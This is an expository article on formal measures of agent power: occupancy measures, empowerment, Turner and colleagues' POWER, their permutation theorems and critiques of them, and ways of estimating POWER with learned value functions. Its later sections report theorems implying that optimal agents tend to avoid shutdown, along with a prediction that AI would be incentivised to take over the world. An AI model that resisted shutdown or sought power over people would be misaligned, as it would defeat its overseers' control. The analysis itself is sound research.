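# Average Value Across Many Tasks as a Measure of Power and Its Relation to Empowerment

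## Values, visit distributions and information channels

Researchers who study decision-making agents have long wanted to measure how much an agent could do from its current position without first specifying its goal. Whether a single number can capture this is an open question, though people seem to make such judgements easily. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) begins with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, just as most would rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned. Salge and his co-authors call the common element preparedness. They think it unlikely that people make these judgements by imagining possible lives with and without the corkscrew and comparing them.

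*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the theory of sequential decisions to define POWER, an average of how well an agent could do across many possible tasks. Klyubin and colleagues (2005) had earlier used information theory to formalize the same idea as empowerment, which measures in bits how much influence an agent's actions have over its future, without reference to any task.

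### Markov decision processes and value

Sequential decisions are usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent acts in discrete steps. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state, regardless of earlier history. According to the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, this is best seen as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. The theorems of Turner and colleagues apply only to finite MDPs, which have finitely many states and actions.

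A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state.

A reward function represents a task or goal by assigning a number to each state. For example, the reward function for "be in the kitchen" assigns 1 to the kitchen and 0 to everywhere else. The textbook chapter presents the hypothesis that everything people mean by goals can be expressed as maximizing expected cumulative reward. This hypothesis matters for POWER because an average over reward functions covers only goals that a reward function can express. Textbooks often let the reward depend on the action too, but Turner and colleagues let it depend only on the state. They also define the environment separately from any reward function, so that they can hold the environment fixed and vary the task.

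The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step.

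The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. The optimal value, V*(s), is the most that any policy achieves from state s. In a finite MDP some deterministic policy achieves it from every state at once, so the agent never needs to randomize. The Q-function singles out the first move: Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, usually the optimal one. Bellman's equations tie the optimal quantities together:

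Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (expected V* of the next state)

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a

A robot stands on a landing with a single door. It can stay there or go through the door into a room, and the door locks behind it. The room is therefore an absorbing state, one that the agent never leaves. The reward per step is 0.5 on the landing and 1 in the room, and γ is 0.9, so the weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 10. Staying on the landing forever has a value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Leaving at once has a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, which is the optimal value of the landing. The optimal Q-value of staying is 0.5 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 9.05. This is well above 5 because it covers one step of staying and then the best policy, which is to leave.

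Conventions about absorbing states differ. In the textbook chapter and in Murphy's survey, an absorbing state gives no reward because it marks the end of an episode. In Turner and colleagues' convention, as in the room example here, the agent keeps receiving whatever reward the reward function assigns to that state, so a dead end can have high value if its reward is high. They also distinguish a terminal state, where every action leads back to the same state, from a 1-cycle, where at least one action does.

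### Visit distributions

Value depends on where the agent goes and on what each place pays. The visit distribution, also known as the occupancy, records only where the agent goes. For a given policy and starting state it is a list with one entry per state, and the entry for state s′ is the discounted number of visits that the agent can expect to make there:

f(s′) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s′ at step t)

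The robot's visit distribution is (10, 0) if it stays on the landing forever and (1, 9) if it leaves at once, where the first entry is for the landing and the second is for the room. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, because the agent is in exactly one state at every step.

Multiplying each entry by the reward of its state and adding up the results gives back the value:

V = Σ f(s′) × R(s′), summed over all states s′

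Value is the inner product of the visit distribution and the reward function, written f · r. Value sums discounted expected rewards over time steps, and the expected reward at each step is a sum over states of probability times reward. Grouping the terms by state instead of by step leaves each state's reward multiplied by its discounted visits.

Value is therefore linear in the occupancy: an equal mixture of two visit distributions has a value halfway between theirs. It is not linear in the policy, which is why *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) switches from policies to occupancies before its geometric analysis. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to leave. Its discounted time on the landing is then 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 1.82, and its visit distribution is about (1.82, 8.18). The robot spends much less time on the landing than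 5.5, the midpoint between 10 for never leaving and 1 for leaving at once. Its visit distribution is a mixture of the distributions for those two policies, with weight 1/11 on never leaving and 10/11 on leaving at once.

The coin-tosser's vector still lies on the straight line between the other two, and something similar holds in every finite MDP. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a proof that the occupancies of all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Its faces come from linear constraints, which require the visits to a state to equal any start there plus the discounted visits that lead into it. Every vector that meets these constraints comes from some policy (*Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, 2026), so the polytope contains exactly the occupancies that the agent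 can produce. Both papers count visits to pairs of a state and an action. Adding up over the actions gives visits to states, which also form a polytope. Several policies can share one occupancy, for instance when they differ only in states that the agent never reaches.

A state's options thus form a set of vectors. Turner and colleagues write F(s) for the visit distributions that deterministic policies produce from state s, and the optimal value becomes a maximum over that set:

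V*(s) = max f · r, over all f in F(s)

Leaving out the randomized policies does not change the optimal value, because a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner comes from a deterministic policy. For the robot on the landing, F contains just (10, 0) and (1, 9). The environment determines these two vectors and the task determines r, so a new task can change which vector is best but not which vectors F contains.

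Some of the vectors may be useless. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution dominated if no reward function and discount rate make it strictly better than all the others. Suppose the door stays unlocked, so the robot can also walk back and forth between the landing and the room. Staying on the landing is better if the landing gives more reward, and going into the room and remaining there is better if the room does. If both give the same reward, every policy ties. Walking back and forth therefore adds a vector to F without raising the optimal value of any task, so a simple count of options would overstate what the robot has gained.

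Authors scale the occupancy in different ways. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) multiplies it by 1 − γ so that its entries add up to 1. The two vectors of the original landing then become the probability distributions (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9). Under Murphy's second reading of the discount rate, in which the robot's run stops with probability 1 − γ at every step, each distribution gives the chance of finding the robot in each place when the run stops.

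An agent can also learn occupancies from data. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) uses a recursion from Peter Dayan's 1993 work that is much like Bellman's. The recursion computes the occupancy from one state using the occupancies from the states that follow it. Learning this way requires only recorded single transitions, so the agent can estimate the occupancy of a policy it has never run.

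### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

The mathematics behind empowerment is the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.) Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the difference between the two, or how much observing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

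I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It comes out the same with X and Y exchanged.

An agent has two buttons, each next to its own lamp. Pressing the first button lights its lamp, which otherwise stays dark. The second button isn't wired to anything, so pressing it does nothing. For each button, let X be the agent's choice to press it or not, and Y the state of its lamp.

| Button | Agent's habit | Entropy of the lamp (bits) | Entropy left, given the press (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
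|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Presses half the time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Works | Presses nine times in ten | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Works | Always presses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing, lamp always dark | Presses half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing, lamp flickers at random | Presses half the time | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The flickering lamp is as unpredictable as a lamp can be, but none of that variation comes from the agent, so the mutual information is zero. It is also zero for the agent that always presses a working button, because that agent has control but never varies its action.

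Channel capacity removes this dependence on habit. A channel is a table of probabilities p(y|x), one row for each input x, and its capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input distribution achieves:

C = max I(X; Y), over all distributions p(x)

The working button has a capacity of 1 bit, whatever the agent usually does with it, and the dead button has a capacity of 0. A loose button whose lamp does the opposite of what it should one time in ten has a capacity of about 0.53 bits. In Shannon's theory, capacity is the highest rate at which someone could send messages reliably through the channel. Salge and colleagues stress that capacity measures potential influence, since the agent need not carry out any of the actions used to calculate it.

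Capacity and optimal value are both maxima over ways of acting. A single deterministic policy is enough to reach the optimal value for a known task, but positive capacity requires the agent to vary its choices, because an agent that always makes the same choice transmits no information.

The probabilities in the table must also describe the effects of the agent's actions. Suppose the lamp beside the dead button runs on a timer, and the agent has learned to press just before it lights. A record of presses and lamp states would show a perfect match, and if the lamp were lit half the time, the mutual information would be 1 bit, even though pressing the button has no effect. Salge and colleagues avoid this error by defining the channel through intervention, as what happens to Y when someone sets X from outside.

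Every MDP contains channels of this kind. The input can be an action, a sequence of actions or a whole policy, and the output is a later state. If the input is a policy and the output is the state at the random stopping time, each row of the table is one of the normalized occupancies that Ji and colleagues use. For the robot on the original landing, the row for staying is (1, 0) and the row for leaving is (0.1, 0.9). These vectors determine both what the robot can earn and how much information its choice of policy gives about where it ends up.

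### The junction state

A junction state is a state from which the agent can move in one step to whichever of N other states it chooses. The move always succeeds, and the agent cannot stay in the junction state. All N states are absorbing, so the agent never leaves the one it enters.

The set F for the junction has N members, one for each door. Choosing door i gives a visit distribution with 1 for the corridor, γ/(1 − γ) for room i (9 when γ = 0.9), and 0 for every other room. None of the N vectors is dominated, because a reward function that gives reward only in room i makes door i strictly better than the rest. Once the agent is inside a room, F contains a single vector, with all the visits in that room, and the agent's choices cannot change it.

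Intuitively, the agent has more options in the corridor than in a room, and more in a corridor with ten doors than in one with two. One tradition scores the corridor by the reward the agent could achieve from it, averaged over the tasks it might face, while the other scores it by the distinguishable futures the agent can choose among.

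## POWER as average optimal value over a distribution of reward functions

Philosophers who hold the dispositional view treat power as a capacity, which a person can have without using it. In the essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner quotes Faridun Sattarov's description of power as a "capacity, ability, or potential" to bring about outcomes. Turner and colleagues treat power more specifically as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

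The optimal value V*(s) already measures how well an agent can pursue one goal from state s. To cover a range of goals, Turner and colleagues choose a reward distribution, which gives the probability of each reward function, and average over it:

average optimal value of s = E[V*(s)] = E[max f · r, over all f in F(s)]

Here E stands for the average over reward functions. The rewards must be bounded so that this average exists.

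POWER takes the maximum for each reward function before averaging, so the agent knows its task when it chooses what to do. If an agent at the junction had to pick a door before learning its task, it would expect the same reward behind every door, and extra doors would not increase that expected reward.

In their worked examples, Turner and colleagues draw the reward of each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. This is the maximum-entropy distribution on that range, so it builds in as few assumptions as possible about which states are good. The largest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one draw, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. A junction with two doors therefore has an average optimal value of 1/2 for the corridor plus 2/3 × γ/(1 − γ) for the better room, or 6.5 when γ = 0.9.

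Average optimal value has two defects as a measure of power. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it is already in, which it can no longer affect. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1: the same junction scores 66.5 at γ = 0.99. POWER corrects both:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward. By Bellman's equation, the remainder is γ times the optimal value from the next step onward, so dividing by γ gives that later value. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns this discounted total into a weighted average per step. POWER is thus the average reward per step that an agent could secure from its next step onward, on the same scale as the rewards.

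At a junction with N doors, the agent spends every later step in the best room, so POWER is N/(N + 1) at every discount rate. Two doors give 0.67, ten give 0.91 and a hundred give 0.99. Each extra door adds less than the one before, because the best existing room is already likely to be good. Inside a room, POWER is 1/2.

### Three states compared

Turner and colleagues compare three states in a small environment, again with independent uniform rewards. One is a terminal state, where the agent can only collect that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2, the expected value of a single draw.

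Another state lets the agent stay where it is or step to a neighboring state, but the neighbor has no option to stay and sends the agent straight back. Call the reward here a and the neighbor's reward b. If a is larger, the agent stays and receives a at every step. If b is larger, it alternates between the two, and from the next step onward its rewards are b, a, b, a and so on. Their weighted average is (b + γa)/(1 + γ). A single expression covers both cases:

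(max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ)

The larger of two draws averages 2/3 and the reward a averages 1/2, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). The agent can reach two rewards, but it can collect the neighboring state's reward only every other step.

The remaining state also has a neighbor, and here the agent can stay in either state. It stays in whichever has the higher reward, so POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate.

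| State | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 1/2 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Can stay, or visit a neighbor and return | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 | 5.79 |
| Two places to stay | 2/3 | 0.67 | 6.50 |

### Limits on how POWER can vary

No policy can do better than collect the highest reward in the environment at every step, so POWER never exceeds the average of that highest reward. A state attains this upper bound if the agent can move from it to any state in one step, with certainty, and can stay in every state. The bound for the two-door junction is 3/4 because its environment has three states, but its POWER is only 2/3 because the agent cannot stay in the corridor.

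POWER is also Lipschitz continuous in the discount rate, so its rate of change with γ is bounded. It therefore has limits as γ approaches 0 and 1, which Turner and colleagues use to define POWER at the two ends. For the state whose neighbor sends the agent back, POWER falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12 at γ = 1. An agent that cares only about its next step can choose the better of the two states for that step, whereas a far-sighted agent also has to count the steps it spends coming back.

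The ranking of two states by POWER can reverse as γ changes. In an example from Turner's essay, two roommates agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year. The first roommate has more POWER when γ is close to 0, and the second has more when γ is close to 1.

Two states have nearly equal POWER if an agent can move from either one to the other in one step with certainty. For rewards between b and c, the difference is at most (c − b)(1 − γ), because an agent in the worse state can spend one step moving to the better one and then act as if it had started there. That step has a weight of only 1 − γ in the discounted average of rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, neighboring states differ by at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. States ten such moves apart differ by at most 0.1 at γ = 0.99. For a far-sighted agent, large differences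 in POWER therefore come from moves that it cannot quickly undo, such as walking through a door that locks behind it.

### Dependence on the reward distribution

These numbers all depend on the uniform distribution. Suppose the distribution instead puts all its probability on one reward function, which assigns 1 to the terminal state and 0 to every other state. The terminal state then has a POWER of 1, the maximum, while the state with two places to stay has a POWER of 0. Any state where an agent can stay, however few options it offers, has maximal POWER under some distribution.

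After Turner (TurnTrout online) presented the definition in a talk, a questioner, habryka, objected that averaging over goals requires choosing how much weight each goal gets, and that someone could choose to sample only goals that an agent achieves by being unable to do anything. Turner replied that in a system with finitely many states, one can use the maximum-entropy distribution, or at least draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. This still requires choosing how to weight goals, though the choice favors no state over another.

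The published paper gives a more general answer that doesn't require defending one distribution. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards to states, a set they call the reward function's orbit. They then count how many members of the orbit give one state more POWER than another.

An environment has three rooms: a cell, a study and a library. The cell is a dead end. A two-way door connects the study and the library, and the agent can stay in either. The rooms' rewards are 1, 2 and 3, in some order. For a single known reward function, the POWER of the cell is the cell's reward, and the POWER of the study is the larger of the study's and the library's rewards.

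| Reward of cell, study, library | POWER of cell | POWER of study |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 |

The cell has more POWER in two cases and the study in four. Swapping the rewards of the cell and the study turns each case where the cell is ahead into one where the study is ahead: (3, 2, 1) becomes (2, 3, 1), and (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, 3, 2). The study is ahead in the other two cases because it has an additional option, the library.

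The same argument works whenever one state's options include a copy of another's. State s contains a copy of state d if relabeling states, by exchanging some of them in pairs, turns every undominated visit distribution available from d into one available from s. Suppose that d has more POWER than s under some reward function, and exchange the rewards in the same pairs. Then:

POWER of s after the exchange ≥ POWER of d before it > POWER of s before it ≥ POWER of d after it

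The first inequality holds because, after the exchange, the agent can do from s whatever it could previously do from d, for the same rewards. The middle one is the assumption. The last holds for the same reason as the first, since repeating the exchange restores the original rewards. The exchange therefore turns every reward function that gives d a higher optimal value than s into one that gives s the higher value, and it never turns two different reward functions into the same one. So at least as many reward functions in the orbit give s the higher value as give d the higher value.

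Turner and colleagues prove this for every discount rate and every bounded reward distribution. A distribution's orbit is the set of its permuted versions. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, permuting them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member and s must have at least as much POWER as d. Earlier versions of the theorems applied only to such distributions.

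Here "most" means only that s ranks above the other state under at least as many permutations as it ranks below it. The theorem also compares only two states at a time. Most permutations may rank a terminal state below a second state, and most may rank the second below a third, but these need not be the same permutations, so the theorem does not show that most permutations agree on the whole ranking.

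### Why seeking POWER can differ from acting optimally

Under Turner and colleagues' definition, one action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the next state is higher. An agent can therefore seek POWER with one action and give it up with the next. In Turner's essay, a clown steals millions of dollars from organized crime and then burns the money. The clown sought POWER by stealing the money and gave it up by burning it, so there is no clear answer to whether he sought power overall.

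An optimal agent is not always likely to seek POWER, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. Turner and colleagues prove this with a counterexample in which, as the agent's γ approaches 1, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, and the second with probability 2/3.

Suppose an agent in a lobby can go to a lounge or a corridor. The corridor leads to two rooms. In the lounge, the agent can stay or move on to the corridor. From the lounge, it can therefore end up in three places, the lounge itself or either room, so the lounge's POWER is the average of the largest of three reward draws, 3/4. From the corridor, it can end up only in one of the two rooms, so the corridor's POWER is 2/3.

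For two thirds of reward functions, however, one of the rooms has the highest reward of these three places. An agent that knows its task is then better off walking straight to the corridor, because going through the lounge would delay it by one step. Going to the lounge is optimal only for the remaining third of reward functions.

The two measures disagree because only POWER takes the size of a loss into account. When the lounge is the best place, an agent that has gone to the corridor can never return and loses 1/4 per step on average. When a room is best, an agent that has gone to the lounge loses only one step, and the loss per step approaches zero as γ approaches 1. POWER averages these losses, so rare but permanent ones count heavily. Optimality probability measures only how often each action is best, regardless of the margin. Turner and colleagues compare POWER to a mean and optimality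 probability to a median.

The measures agree in a similar example from Turner's essay. The agent can eat candy, which ends its choices, or wait and then choose between eating chocolate and hugging a friend. For a far-sighted agent, waiting leads to a POWER of 2/3 and candy to 1/2, and waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. Here the agent can reach the chocolate and the hug only by waiting, whereas in the other layout it can reach both rooms without going through the lounge.

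### Which actions are optimal for most reward functions

Turner and colleagues use the permutation argument to prove separate theorems about optimal actions. Suppose one action gives access to a copy of every visit distribution available through a second action, and the agent can reach the states beyond these two actions only by taking one of them. Then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second, for most permutations of any reward distribution and at every discount rate. The lounge does not satisfy this condition because its routes to the rooms are one step longer than the corridor's, so relabeling states cannot make them match.

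Exact copies like these are rare in realistic environments. The theorems for an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future apply more widely, because only the states that the agent visits in the long run matter. If one set of long-run possibilities contains a copy of a smaller set, then for most permutations such an agent ends up in the larger set rather than the smaller one. So if the agent could stay forever in one state but could also stay forever somewhere else, then for most permutations it is optimal to end up outside that first state. The agent may still pass through it, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room and then move on.

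An agent cannot leave a terminal state, so it can reach other outcomes only by never entering one. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, treating death as a move to a single "game over" state. A living player can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes, so most permutations of a reward function make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the game's normal score. If a single terminal state represents an agent being shut down, the same reasoning implies that most permutations make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

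*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a common summary of these theorems, which is that optimal policies for random reward functions tend to move to high-power states in a wide class of environments. The restriction to certain environments is essential because the claim is false in general, as the lobby example shows.

The theorems also do not show that agents would take power from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they write that they do not yet understand when or whether seeking POWER disempowers others. In a review of Turner's essay, John Wentworth pointed out that this kind of MDP is a poor setting for such questions because it treats the whole world as one indivisible state, which makes it hard to describe resources or several agents competing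 for them. Turner agreed with the criticism.

### Are all permutations equally likely?

Counting permutations gives each the same weight, but people do not choose reward functions by shuffling rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit are more likely to arise in practice than others. They write that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under the conditions of their theorems. They concede that there is other information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they maintain that it may be hard to find the members of an orbit that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

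In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this leaves little basis for predicting what an agent will do. He considers an agent that can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It values shutdown at 3, each of two states in the left room at 2, each of two states in the right room at 1 and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. Most permutations of these values would lead it to do something else, but the agent acts on the values it has. The number of such permutations matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them instead.

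Thorstad doubts that it could, and compares the agent to someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values of these two outcomes would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean it is luck that most people are not robbers. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the share of permutations that lead to a crime, without making the person much more likely to commit one. The strength of this reply depends on how reliably training gives an agent the values its designers want, which the theorems cannot settle because they don't model training.

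Thorstad also objects that the theorems' conclusions depend on how a model divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in each of the other rooms, and the theorems then imply that entering it is optimal under most permutations. The effect can be large. If shutdown is one of 100 places where an agent can stay forever, it has the highest reward of them in 1% of permutations. If the modeler splits shutdown into 100 such states and leaves the other 99 places alone, one of the shutdown states has the highest reward in about half of permutations.

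This poses a dilemma for anyone who uses the theorems to predict that agents will resist shutdown. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers could prevent the problem by offering it to them. If agents would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly, the number of states doesn't reliably predict what agents want. Thorstad finds the second answer more plausible. That answer also undermines the original argument, which depended on shutdown being a single state among many.

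Other work keeps the general idea but changes the assumptions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a more general framework than MDPs to defend the claim that power is useful for many goals. It argues that such results predict behavior better if agents will have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the assumption that agents act optimally and studies decision procedures that a change of parameters can direct toward different outcomes. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that, in this work, the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. The result still counts parameter settings, however, and a training process may be far more likely to produce some settings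 than others.

In that 2022 dissertation, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. A year later, Turner added a note to the essay on seeking power, describing it as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's main criticism is that the essay gives a badly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning.

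## Estimating average value from learned multi-task value functions

Calculating POWER exactly requires the optimal value of a state for every reward function in the distribution. In small examples such as the junction, this reduces to the average of the largest of a few random draws. In larger environments, one can instead draw n reward functions, find the optimal value for each and average:

estimated POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × mean of [V*(s) − R(s)] over the n reward functions

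Sampling error is easy to control. At the two-door junction with independent uniform rewards, an estimate from a single reward function has a standard deviation of 0.24 around the true value of 2/3. Averaging over a hundred reward functions reduces the standard error to 0.024, and averaging over ten thousand reduces it to 0.0024. Comparing two states takes fewer samples if both are evaluated on the same reward functions. For the corridor and one of its rooms, this cuts the number needed by 60%.

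Solving the environment again for each reward function takes the most computation. A value function that takes the task as an extra input avoids this, because one trained network can evaluate many tasks. Researchers developed such networks mainly to help agents take on new tasks quickly, but averaging their outputs also gives an estimate of POWER.

### Goal-conditioned value functions

In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Schaul, Horgan and colleagues trained value functions V(s, g) that generalize to new goals g as well as new states s. They factored observed values into one vector per state and one per goal, then trained a model to predict these vectors.

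If a network computes value as the inner product of a state vector and a goal vector, a state's average value over goals is the inner product of its vector and the average goal vector. Turner and colleagues note that Schaul and colleagues' method learns regularities across value functions, which suggests that some states are valuable for many reward functions. No study appears to have tested whether trained networks represent average value internally. Recovering the average from a factored network would be weak evidence that they do, because it is a linear function of the state vector whether or not the network uses it.

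Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 in the goal state g and 0 everywhere else. In the sum of visits times rewards, only the term for g remains, so the value of a policy is its discounted occupancy of the goal:

V(s, g) = f(g)

If the environment is deterministic and the agent can stay at the goal, the optimal value is γᵈ/(1 − γ), where d is the number of steps to the goal.

The average says something about the agent's options only if the policy adapts to the goal. Since the entries of any visit distribution add up to 1/(1 − γ), a fixed policy's average value over all S possible goal states is 1/(S(1 − γ)) from every starting state. The two-door junction has three states, and with γ = 0.9 the values are:

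| Start | Policy | Goal: corridor | Goal: room 1 | Goal: room 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Always enters room 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Room 1 | Always enters room 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Corridor | Best for each goal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 6.33 |
| Room 1 | Best for each goal | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |

The fixed policy scores the same in the corridor as in a room the agent can never leave. This is true for any reward distribution that gives every state the same mean reward. If some goals have more weight than others, a fixed policy's average varies between states, but it measures how much time the policy spends at the heavily weighted goals.

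### Suboptimal POWER

Trained networks and people rarely find the best policy for every task. In the talk on power, TurnTrout imagined a dozen soldiers about to shoot someone. Seeing some strange sequence of movements might incapacitate the soldiers, and an optimal policy would start with that sequence. The person's average optimal value is therefore high, even though nobody in that position could find the sequence.

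Turner and colleagues handle such cases with a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the best policy the agent knows about. Suboptimal POWER is the average reward per step that these policies earn from the next step onward. It equals POWER if pol always returns an optimal policy.

In their example, an agent can go left or right and then ends up in one of five terminal states. Half of the actions on the left lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third terminal state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. The number of actions is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, so an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare ones. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, suboptimal POWER is:

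| What the agent knows | At the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 (mean reward) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 (best of 3 draws) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 (best of 5 draws) | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The random policy earns only the mean reward because it ignores the task. Learning more raises the agent's power at the start, although the environment stays the same. The direction that gives the agent more power also changes from left to right as it learns more.

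It is hard to say which policies a real agent could find. When asked about this, TurnTrout suggested limiting the algorithm's data or search time, but had no clean answer. Daniel Filan objected that it is no longer obvious that a trained Atari player is a function of a goal. TurnTrout replied that the definition was mainly a conceptual tool. A network that takes the task as an input avoids Filan's objection, because it provides a policy for each task.

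### Successor features

Successor features make it cheap to evaluate a known policy on a new task. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, R(s) = φ(s) · w, where φ(s) lists the features and w gives their weights in the current task. A robot's features might be its speed and its height, for example. The successor features ψ of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect to accumulate, so:

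Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

*Predictive representations* (2024) explains that successor features are the discounted occupancies when each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto et al., 2016) combined these features with generalized policy improvement. The agent keeps a library of policies and uses their successor features to evaluate each one on the new task. In each state, it takes the action with the highest Q-value under any policy in the library. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) notes that, from any state, the resulting policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as every policy in the library.

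Generalized policy improvement can do much better than any single policy in its library. Suppose ten rooms form a ring, the agent must move to a neighboring room at every step, and the library contains two policies, "always clockwise" and "always counterclockwise". An agent that starts in the goal room returns every ten steps under either policy, for a value of 1.54 at γ = 0.9. With generalized policy improvement, the agent steps out in one direction, then turns around because the other policy would bring it back at once. It therefore visits the goal every other step, for a value of 5.26.

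The best value in the library for each task, averaged over tasks, is a lower bound on average optimal value if the values are exact. Ji and colleagues use an average of this kind, the expected return of the best pre-trained skill under random rewards. The bound can be far too low. In the ring, it gives the goal room a value of 1.54 for that goal, but the agent can earn 5.26 by combining the same two policies.

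The method depends on suitable features and policies. Barreto and colleagues proved a result formalizing the intuition that an agent should do well on a new task if it has seen a similar one. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to tasks whose rewards are not exact weighted sums of the features. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) addresses generalization to unseen tasks by making the task vector an input to the successor features, so that a single network covers a family of policies.

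### Forward-backward representations

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposes learning the features and policies together, from data without rewards. The forward function F(s, a, z) represents the future after taking action a in state s and then following policy π_z. The backward function B(s′) represents the ways to reach s′. Training adjusts them so that F(s, a, z) · B(s′) approximates the discounted visits to s′, relative to how common s′ is in the data.

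To use the trained functions on a reward function r, one averages r(s′)B(s′) over recorded states to get the task vector z. The Q-function is then F(s, a, z) · z, and π_z takes the action that maximizes it. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) derives this by writing the Q-function as the matrix of discounted visits times the vector of rewards. Since F and B factor the matrix, multiplying B by the rewards first gives z.

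If the factorization is exact for every z, π_z is optimal for every reward function. One can then estimate POWER by drawing reward functions, computing z for each, and using the largest F · z over the available actions as V*(s) in the sampling formula.

However, exact factorization is rarely possible. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that the vectors need at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs. A grid of 100 cells with four actions would need 400 entries, and a continuous environment would need infinitely many. With fewer entries, the error in the optimal Q-function is arbitrarily large for some reward functions. This is a worst-case result, so the average error over a particular reward distribution could still be small.

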